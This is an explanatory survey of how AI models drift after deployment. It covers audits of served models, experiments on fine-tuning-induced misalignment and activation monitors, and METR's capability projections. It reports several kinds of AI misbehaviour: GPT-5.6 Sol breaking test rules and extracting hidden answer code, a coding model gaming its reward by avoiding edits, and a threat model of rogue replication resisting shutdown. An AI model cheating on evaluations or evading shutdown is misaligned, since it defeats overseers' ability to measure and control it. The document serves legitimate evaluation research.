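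Other tests have found changes of this kind. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. It compared two tests of ChatGPT-5, run under the same model name in August and October 2025. In August, harmful behaviours such as flattery and feeding a delusion outweighed helpful ones, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. By October the balance had reversed. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, so differences in how the two teams ran the test probably don't explain the change. The size of the reversal is less certain, because another AI model graded the conversations. Human graders, who assessed only the October conversations, put the balance at about 2.6 to 1 in favour of helpful behaviour.

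OpenAI does state in its documentation that this name points to whatever version ChatGPT currently uses, so users had reason to expect changes but couldn't know when they would happen. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a more puzzling case, in which researchers questioned Anthropic's Sonnet 5 every day through its chat interface. On 6 of 29 days, it gave a different date for the end of its training data. On exactly those days, its comments were about 16% longer and it rated proposed political reforms as less consequential. Anthropic was probably serving a different model or configuration under the same name. An auditor who tested on one random day would have had about a one-in-five chance of measuring the unusual version without knowing it.

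Abraham and Bucknall looked at whether outsiders could at least match a published safety evaluation to the model they are using. Seven of the nine providers they scored publish quantitative safety results, but none offers a way to check that the model now being served is the one it evaluated. This reflects providers' choices more than technical limits. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployed model with a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that the model has not changed.

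Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A large shift in capability or in refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a smaller measured drift would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt would require disclosure. The first two depend on someone measuring the model regularly, and the third on the provider reporting its own changes. Providers could tune their models to the test questions while behaviour the questions don't cover drifted, so the researchers suggest changing the questions from time to time.

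*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends that companies building on a served model run their own tests before adopting an update. The companies would set separate requirements for each kind of risk, such as perfectly formatted output or no security faults, and hold back an update that fails any of them. In the paper's small trial, database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the researchers took as a possible sign of a hidden change. This is weak evidence, because each prompt was run only three to five times. A task that succeeds 90% of the time has a 24% chance of passing all five runs one day and failing at least one of five the next.

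Holding back an update also works only if the old version is still available. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the old version, but it still needs new tests when it upgrades. Scores on 200 questions about truthfulness, bias and safety changed several times as much from one generation to the next as chance would explain, across three generations each of the open models Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma.

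### Routine monitoring and its costs

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for putting the same questions to AI models daily or weekly and keeping the answers. Their best argument is that nobody can collect this record afterwards. A researcher can't go back after an election to collect the answers a chatbot gave voters before it, and the retired models in Facchini's audit can no longer be queried either.

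*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes Metaxa and Engler's own system, AI Watchman, which queries AI models about 421 social issues every week. In September 2025, as Texas debated a bill on abortion medication, the system recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion, which returned to normal a week later. An annual audit would almost certainly have missed this. But a false alarm would also look like a short-lived rise. If each topic had a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, there would be about 21 a week. Metaxa and Engler say their examples don't prove a cause.

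The main obstacle is cost. Metaxa and Engler's early work suggests repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times for a reliable result. AI Watchman draws on more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages, and running one prompt per page 20 times would take 60,000 calls a week for a single model, about a quarter of Facchini's total for the whole study. They want AI companies to make research access cheaper and foundations to help pay for shared systems.

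It would be cheaper to run the large test only when a small one detects a change. Hourly checks of token probabilities could serve as the small test, but only where the provider reveals those probabilities, and they would miss changes confined to the chat interface. This gap is serious because most people use the chat interface, where the model can behave quite differently. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o scored 70% higher for harmful behaviour through the developers' interface than through the chat interface.

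Legal risk is another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could include benchmarking. Like Metaxa and Engler, they want legislators to protect researchers who test models in the public interest.

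## Retrained models that shift inside before their answers change

Outside auditors can only measure a served model's answers, but a company that retrains a model itself can also measure its activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt. In an experiment from October 2026, one model's activations shifted steadily as the harmful share of its training data rose, but its answers barely changed until that share reached 90%.

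The experiment appears in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan wanted to measure small changes in a model's tendencies, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or accepts being shut down. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can change these tendencies. Harmful examples on one narrow subject can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

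### Checking the instrument against itself

Studies of emergent misalignment often compare two very low rates. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version of a model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.9%. Answers to the same question are not independent, so the actual number needed is higher.

Kaplan's own test has 30 questions on self-interest, such as whether the model would turn down access that its task doesn't need, and 30 on accepting human oversight. Each question comes in six wordings. A further 35 requests test whether the model refuses clearly harmful tasks. Another AI model labels each answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

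The first check compared each version of a model with itself. Every version answered all the questions twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers had to be noise. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then had the same answers labelled a second time to separate the sources of noise. The labelling model caused only 2–16% of the variability in the main comparisons. Most of the rest came from randomness in the tested model, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better labelling model.

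The self-interest questions would detect a drift four times out of five only if it reached about 3 points in a reasoning model that gave aligned answers 95% of the time, or 6.5 to 11 points in models with more variable answers. The 35 harmful requests could detect a drift only if it reached 11 to 23 points.

When a comparison detects no drift, Kaplan reports how large an undetected drift could still be. For example, if the 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 0.9, the reported bound is 2.9 points in either direction.

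### Steady change inside, flat answers outside

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions. Only Qwen has a phase for reasoning step by step before it answers. Across versions of each model, the share of subtly harmful answers in the training data ranged from none to all, and the rest were correct. Kaplan compared each version with the version of the same model trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

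Kaplan also measured the models' activations using a method from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). The last two columns show the reading for power-seeking, the trait closest to the self-interest questions, as a percentage of its total shift between training on no harmful data and training on only harmful data.

| Harmful share | Qwen's answers, reasoning on | Qwen's answers, reasoning off | Llama's answers | Qwen's internal reading | Llama's internal reading |
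|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | – | 20% | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – | 49% | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% | 94% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% | – |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable drift up to 75% harmful data, though a drift of up to 2.9 points could have gone undetected at 75%. With reasoning off, the same model's answers drifted steadily, roughly in step with the internal reading. The results were similar for medical questions that were not in the training data, where the 75% version gave harmful answers to 2% with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

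In Llama, the answers and the internal reading both moved with the harmful share. Kaplan describes both as near their full shift at a 75% share, but the answers had made only 61% of theirs. No Llama version was between 0% and 75%, so the data can't show whether the two rose together.

Results for a second topic, financial advice, differed more between the models. Training on risky rather than prudent advice lowered Llama's self-interest score by 41 points. Qwen's fell by 6 points with reasoning on, but the drop was no longer statistically significant once Kaplan excluded replies that took no clear position.

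An overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run with seven tendencies, training on entirely harmful data changed the combined score by a statistically insignificant 2.6 points, even though self-interest alone fell by about 18 points.

### Projecting from the flat answers

The table compares separate fine-tunes of the same original model, not one model over time. Suppose a company retrains Qwen every month, the harmful share of the training data starts at zero and rises by 5 percentage points a month, and the company's limit is a 10-point fall in the self-interest score.

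At month 15, the data are 75% harmful and the score with reasoning on has fallen by 1.2 points. Extending that line gives a fall of 1.6 points at month 20, when the data are entirely harmful. In Kaplan's second training run at 75%, the score fell by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval that reached 4.7. Even if the company took 4.7 as the true fall, the projection for month 20 would be only 6.3. The company would see no reason for an extra test, yet the score would cross the limit at about month 19.

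Tests with reasoning off would have shown the problem much earlier. At month 5 the score is down 4.7 points, and a straight-line projection reaches the limit between months 10 and 11. The decline accelerates, so the score actually reaches the limit between months 7 and 8. But the 90% interval for the month-5 reading includes a fall of 9.2 points, so the score could plausibly reach the limit in less than two weeks. Under the rule, an extra test is therefore due immediately.

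If customers always use the model with reasoning on, a low score with reasoning off does not mean that they are getting bad answers. The score is more useful as an alert level. However, operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, and a model that passes in one setting can fail in another. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off.

### Why a little reasoning makes such a difference

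At 75% harmful data, just 256 tokens of reasoning cut the drift in self-interest from 21 points to 5, even though the limit usually stopped the model before it had finished reasoning. When Kaplan inserted 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence instead, the drift fell from 23 points to 15. So the content of the reasoning matters. Having any text before the answer may also help, but the evidence for this is weak, since only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant.

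Kaplan found that only 6 of 349 replies from the 75% version fit one worrying explanation, that the model reasoned towards a bad answer and then wrote a good one. Another possibility is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also bring back behaviour from the model's original safety training.

Reasoning raises every version's score, which leaves less room for differences to show, but this ceiling explains only part of the effect. With reasoning off, retraining on the 75% harmful data cut the odds of an aligned answer by a factor of about five. The same cut in the odds with reasoning on would have lowered the score by about 12 points, but the score fell by only 1.2.

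### Small models and questions that look like tests

The evidence for the jump at 90% comes from one training run each at 90%, 95% and 99%, although the three agree. Kaplan also ran these versions on different rented servers from the comparison version. Scores for an unchanged model varied between servers by up to 3 points, which is too little to explain a fall of 9 points or more. It is unknown whether reasoning hides drift over such a wide range in larger models.

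Kaplan caused the drift deliberately, using known amounts of harmful examples on a known subject. Kaplan did not test a provider's ordinary updates or a model that conceals its behaviour on purpose.

The questions were also easy to recognise as tests. Two AI judges rated how likely they were to come from a test at 6 out of 7 on average. The self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than the others, which is mildly reassuring. But all the questions were invented, and Kaplan had no sample of real ones to compare them with, so this result can't show how the model would treat a real user.

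### How to read a trait from activations

To find a direction for a trait such as power-seeking, Nghiem and colleagues give the original model five instructions that encourage the trait and five that discourage it, each paired with the same 30 questions. They record the activations at one layer of the model just before it begins to answer. If h₊ is the average over the 150 encouraging prompts and h₋ the average over the 150 discouraging ones, the direction is

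d = (h₊ − h₋) / |h₊ − h₋|.

After each stage of fine-tuning, they run 115 neutral prompts and average the activations again. The reading is the distance the average has moved along d:

shift = (h_new − h_original) · d.

This example uses two activations, though a layer in a real model has thousands. If h₊ is (5, 1) and h₋ is (1, 4), the difference h₊ − h₋ is (4, −3). Its length is 5, so dividing by the length gives d = (0.8, −0.6). If fine-tuning moves the average on neutral prompts from (2, 2) to (3, 1.5), the average changes by (1, −0.5), and the shift along d is 1 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × (−0.6) = 1.1 towards power-seeking.

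The name of a direction can be misleading, because fine-tuning changes many things at once and some of those changes lie partly along d. Kaplan found that training Qwen on correct medical advice shifted its power-seeking reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful content, without making its answers less aligned. An alarm based on distance from the original model would have gone off for a harmless update. A company therefore needs to compare the retrained model with a matched version trained on harmless data, as Kaplan did.

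Two fine-tunes on the same data can also give different readings. For power-seeking, changing only the random starting point moved the reading by 16% of the full shift. At a harmful share of 25%, the reading was 20%, barely larger than that variation, so a company with a single training run could not have been confident that the model had shifted.

### Do internal readings warn early?

To study timing directly, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four open models. Every 10 training steps, they took readings on seven traits and measured how often the models' answers were misaligned. They used some of the runs to fit a formula that predicts the misalignment rate from the seven readings, and set an alarm at 6%. On 468 checkpoints from runs on other training data, the alarm missed 4 of the 217 with misalignment rates above 6% and went off wrongly on 5 of the other 251.

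This is a very good detector, but it gave little advance notice. Nghiem and colleagues point out that the alarm came at or before the crossing in 20 of the 24 runs that crossed 6%, but it came before the crossing in only 4 of them. In 16 it came at the same checkpoint, and in the remaining 4 it came after. The short notice is unsurprising, because they fitted the formula to behaviour at the same checkpoint, not a later one. The main benefit is that reading activations takes much less work than generating and grading answers.

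In two other experiments, internal changes came only slightly before behavioural changes, if at all. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), internal changes generally paralleled changes in behaviour. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), internal change was fastest at the same time as behavioural change or slightly before it.

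OpenAI researchers found a much longer lead in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features, to track one feature associated with toxic characters. The feature became much more active when only 5% of the data were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. If the share of bad data grew by 5 percentage points a month, the feature would give 4 months' warning for health advice and 14 for code.

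However, Wang and colleagues chose this feature from 2.1 million partly because it could make a normal model misbehave in the way they were studying. A company looking for an unknown problem would not know which feature to watch.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) reports an internal signal at 1% harmful data, while the generated text showed no sign until the share exceeded 7.5%. But Kaplan's power-seeking reading had not moved at 7.5%. The amount of warning depends on which internal reading is used and which answers it is compared with. In Qwen, the internal reading shifted well before the answers did with reasoning on, but only slightly before, if at all, with reasoning off. Someone without access to the activations can therefore get much of the same warning by switching reasoning off.

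Early readings would be most useful where behaviour fails suddenly. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which models stayed safe for several steps of fine-tuning and then deteriorated rapidly. But to calculate a crossing time from an internal reading, a company has to know the level at which the answers change. For Qwen with reasoning on, that level was somewhere between 71% and 94% of the full shift. Kaplan could find this range only by training the model on almost entirely harmful data.

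A company would have to train enough bad versions of its own model in the same way. When Nghiem and colleagues left harmful advice out of the data they used to fit the formula, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in runs on such advice. When they also removed the only remaining dataset that pushed all four models past the limit, it missed 68%. A formula fitted on some models also doesn't always work on another. Theirs missed every dangerous checkpoint on a larger Qwen model, and still missed 16% after refitting.

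### Models that learn while in use

Most companies fix a model's weights before release, so gradual internal change has mainly been something researchers produce on purpose. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that such change would become routine if models updated their weights as people used them. Its example is a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Some users object to a refusal and explain, often truthfully, that they are security professionals. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant refuses less and less, and its original safety evaluation no longer describes it.

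The article proposes re-evaluating a model automatically if it moves more than a set distance from its tested state. It also predicts that internal monitoring will reveal decay before behaviour changes. Kaplan's results for Qwen support that prediction, but they also show that a limit on raw distance would trigger re-evaluation after harmless learning. Repeated retraining adds another difficulty, because the formula from Nghiem and colleagues failed when fine-tuning began from an already misaligned model, and refitting it did not fully solve the problem.

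In January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* described the most advanced models as still far from learning this way. One obstacle is that new training tends to overwrite what a model already knows, although the article quoted an Anthropic researcher who expected a satisfying solution within the year.

The coding company Cursor already does something close to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. It tests each version for significant losses before release. Cursor described the method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science.

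With updates this frequent, small losses can add up unnoticed. If each version scored 0.1 points lower than the last, the total loss would reach 3 points after 30 versions, or just over six days. A test that compared each version with its predecessor, and couldn't detect changes smaller than 3 points, would pass every one. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would catch the decline.

Cursor caught one such trend in Composer. Part of the model's training reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward. They say the rate would otherwise have dropped steeply. It was reasonable to project the trend because its cause would have continued to act with each retraining.

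Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the argument that a model could learn on the job without new weights, by keeping months of experience in a very long prompt. Kaplan tried a small version of this by placing 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question, as if Qwen had written the answers in them. The self-interest score changed by less than a point, though Qwen ran out of tokens before answering 55 of the 790 questions. Kaplan ran this test only with reasoning on, and training on 75% harmful data also appeared to have no effect in that setting.

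## METR's six-month projection of AI capability

METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do without human help, tracks a trend across separate models, whereas Cursor's trend came from one model that the company kept retraining. The safety margin shrinks as models become more capable. In November 2025, METR projected how capable OpenAI's models could become over the next six months and judged that even its worst case would be safe.

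### How METR measures time horizon

METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to do it and timing them. An AI model then attempts each task several times as an agent that can run commands and edit files over many steps. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time of tasks on which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this measures difficulty, not how long the model works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

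The prediction comes from a fitted curve. For a task that takes people t hours, METR models the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the OpenAI coding model in the November report, had a 50% horizon of 2.7 hours and an 80% horizon of half an hour, which implies a β of about 0.82. The curve then gives it a 16% chance on a task that takes a person 20 hours.

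The curve doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are also based on the times of people new to the project, such as a freelancer on their first day. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

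### A worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes

METR was concerned about two developments that could lead to humans losing control of AI. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI system obtains money and computers and keeps itself running while people try to shut it down. Either could begin inside a company before it released a model, so METR wanted to know what OpenAI might build next as well as what it had already built.

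The measured horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the straight-line formula for crossing time doesn't work here. A straight line from GPT-5 in August 2025 through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November would not reach 20 hours for about 12 years. With exponential growth, the horizon after t months is

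horizon = 2.7 × 2^(t/d),

where d is the doubling time. METR's original study, from March 2025, found a doubling time of about 7 months since 2019 and about 4 months more recently. Over six months, the slower rate gives 4.9 hours and the faster one 7.6. The time needed to reach a given level is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. From 2.7 hours to 20 is 2.9 doublings, which would take 20 months at the slower rate and just under 12 at the faster one.

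These are best estimates, but METR wanted an upper bound, so it used the bootstrap, resampling task groups, tasks and attempts. Each resample gave a slightly different horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past few years. METR projected each pair forward from 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model in internal use. For each future date, it then took the 97.5th percentile, which only one projection in 40 exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes.

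A rough check gives a similar answer. The top of the measured range is 5.8 hours, and eight months of growth (six plus the 60-day head start) at the 7-month doubling time raises that to 12.9 hours. At the 4-month doubling time, it becomes 23 hours. The 23-hour figure combines an unlikely starting point with the faster of the two trends, much like adding the worst growth to the worst sizing error in a steam generator tube. But the difference between the two results shows how much the worst case depends on which years of growth the analyst includes.

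METR acknowledged many other ways to do the calculation and believed that most would give a result below 20 hours, so it based its safety argument on that ceiling. It also said that confidential information from OpenAI, which outsiders can't check, supported the figure.

### Why METR considered 20 hours safe

A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail half the time on tasks of that length, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. METR expected the horizon for 80% success to be about four times shorter, so agents would fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all ten attempts at two programming projects that METR thought would take a person more than 20 hours.

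METR also believed that its tasks overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. Models that solved hour-long coding problems had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers gained little or nothing from AI tools, even though the best models then had time horizons of about an hour.

A tenfold speed-up is especially hard to reach because people still have to check the work. If researchers spend 15% of the original time reviewing and correcting what an AI writes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1 / 0.15, or 6.7 times, however fast the AI is. METR thought reviewing code in detail takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas, so a tenfold gain would require almost full automation with little oversight. Rogue replication would require an agent to work reliably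 while police and fraud investigators try to stop it.

These are good reasons to think that 20 hours was on the safe side of the limit, but METR never said where the limit was. Similarly, a pipe inspector who is confident that 4 mm of wall is enough, without knowing the minimum, can approve the pipe until the next inspection but can't calculate its remaining life. METR's projection could therefore support a conclusion that held for six months, but not an estimate of when AI capability would cross the limit.

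METR's statement explicitly excepted a break in the trend caused by an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. METR could not rule out such a break, and called the extrapolation "very uncertain" for that reason. It had been making forward projections for only about eight months. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances, which it did not verify, that the company had not trained the model to hide its abilities and knew of no evidence contradicting the results. METR said it hoped to work with developers to build systems that would catch breaks in the trend early.

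### OpenAI's later models

METR added GPT-5.2 to its public measurements in early February 2026 and GPT-5.3-Codex about two weeks later. Both had time horizons of about six and a half hours, roughly half the projected worst case for April.

METR had changed its measuring method in the meantime. In January, it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two early versions of GPT-4. On March 3, METR corrected a statistical mistake. Its software had been penalizing steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow and exaggerated the horizons of the strongest models. METR found that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

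The two changes affect the figures in opposite directions. If the new suite raised the later OpenAI models' figures as much as it raised GPT-5's, their six and a half hours would have been about 4.2 on the suite that METR used for its projection. If the new suite made no difference and the figures already include the full 20% correction, the six and a half hours would have been about 8. Both results are below the worst case of 13.4 hours.

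The best estimates did less well. GPT-5.2 came out in December, one month after the projection, when the two trend lines were at 3.0 and 3.2 hours. Even at 4.2 hours, the model was well above both. By February the lines had reached 3.6 and 4.5 hours, and GPT-5.3-Codex was near or above the upper one. A plan based on the central trend would have been too slow, and the projection was safe only because it allowed a wide margin for error.

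This is one successful test, and an easy one, because a sound method's 97.5th percentile should hold 39 times out of 40. It also covers only models that OpenAI released, whereas METR meant its projection to include unreleased ones.

The claim that benchmarks overstate real ability has held up too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks on their own:

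| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon on real work of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The March figure is about an eighth of GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon on METR's tasks. But the real-work horizon was still doubling about every five months, so the gap only delays the danger. These numbers are rough because OpenAI estimated the success rates itself and its researchers' tasks differ from METR's.

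### Anthropic's faster rise

METR's projection covered only OpenAI, and the time horizons of Anthropic's models rose faster. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a corrected time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR tested that version in March, a month before the date of its worst-case projection for OpenAI.

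On the November 2025 scale, those 16 hours could be anywhere from about 10 to 20 hours, depending on how much the new suite and the correction affected this model's result. So Mythos Preview may or may not have passed 13 hours 25 minutes on that scale. It was clearly above the central trend, since even the 4-month doubling time gave only 5.4 hours for March.

A projection for Anthropic would have needed a higher worst case. METR's worst case for OpenAI was five times the measured horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, also released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes when first measured, and five times that is about 24 hours. That worst case would have included the best estimate for Mythos Preview, but METR could not have used it to argue that models would stay below 20 hours. For a claim about the whole industry, the projection has to start from the most capable developer.

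Forecasts for the industry as a whole did fall behind. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast from January 14 of that year. The growth rate from 2019 to 2025 implied that the best model would have a horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, raised this to 24 hours because growth seemed to have sped up, and gave only a 20% chance that the figure would be below 15. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Mythos Preview passed 15 hours in March, nine months before the forecast period ended.

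Whether growth had accelerated depended partly on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, METR calculated a doubling time of 165 days with the old task suite and 131 with the new one. For models released since 2024, the figures were 109 and 89 days. With an 89-day doubling time, the best estimate for six months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been 11 hours instead of 4.9 or 7.6. METR thought the new suite probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the suite.

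### Running out of long tasks

By then the suite had too few hard tasks to measure the best models. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert, and none takes more than 30. METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and had estimated the times for the rest. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, it fails too few to show where its ability ends, so the upper end of the confidence interval rises sharply. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

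Small choices in the analysis then have large effects. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6, which was closest to the edge of the suite, in several ways:

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12.0 hours |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
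| Only tasks that METR has not published | 7.2 hours |

The third calculation improves the model's record but lowers its horizon by a quarter. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few failures on very easy tasks force it to slope gently. A gentle slope makes the curve cross 50% at a longer task length, where there are almost no tasks whose results could lower it. Without those failures, the curve drops more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

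The adjustment for human times matters because those times are imprecise. METR's analysis suggests that four-fifths of its estimates for tasks without a usable human time are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to include several overestimates, which inflates the horizon of any model that completes them. METR also considers the 7.6-hour figure very uncertain. The last row mostly reflects five published research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, so the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

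In November 2025, METR estimated how high its task suite could measure by combining the best result that any model had achieved on each task into one imaginary agent. This agent's time horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks that seemed broken, and METR warned that this was biased upwards. The worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes was therefore near the limit of what the suite could measure, and the 20-hour ceiling was beyond it. If an OpenAI model had reached the worst case, METR would have had trouble confirming it. In May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its public chart, it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

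### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's next full report on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came on June 26, 2026, a little over seven months after the projection. This time, rule-breaking by the model made the result almost impossible to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

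| Treatment of rule-breaking attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The lowest figure is about the same as Opus 4.6's, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. A model that copies the answer has not shown whether it could solve the task honestly, so the standard method probably underestimates a model that often breaks the rules.

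Whether to count rule-breaking successes had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting them would have raised its horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, a factor of 1.4, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. This argument was weaker than the one in November, when METR used a measurement to check that the model was on trend before projecting further. In June it used the trend to judge a new model that it couldn't measure properly. The trend could not show whether that model had departed from it, so only the scores from OpenAI could have revealed a jump in capability.

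### Cost comparisons, research tasks and judgement

In July 2026 METR introduced the "expenditure horizon," a measure that does not depend on pass-or-fail tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI and human workers achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

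Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. This kind of scale can measure small improvements and has no hardest task beyond which it stops working. However, the human data used for comparison is weak because it comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record.

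METR included a restricted version of the speedrun among the five tasks in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that September. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten working days before release. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR found a moderate improvement over Claude Fable 5.1 and no sudden jump, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*. On long tasks, it saw weaknesses that a human specialist would probably have avoided, and it thought the model was unlikely to automate AI research completely. Anthropic did not pay for the work but could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

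METR has since rebuilt its time horizon chart as well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A trend from tasks that a computer can score may therefore be little help in predicting when models will be able to choose good research directions, which a tenfold speed-up would probably require.

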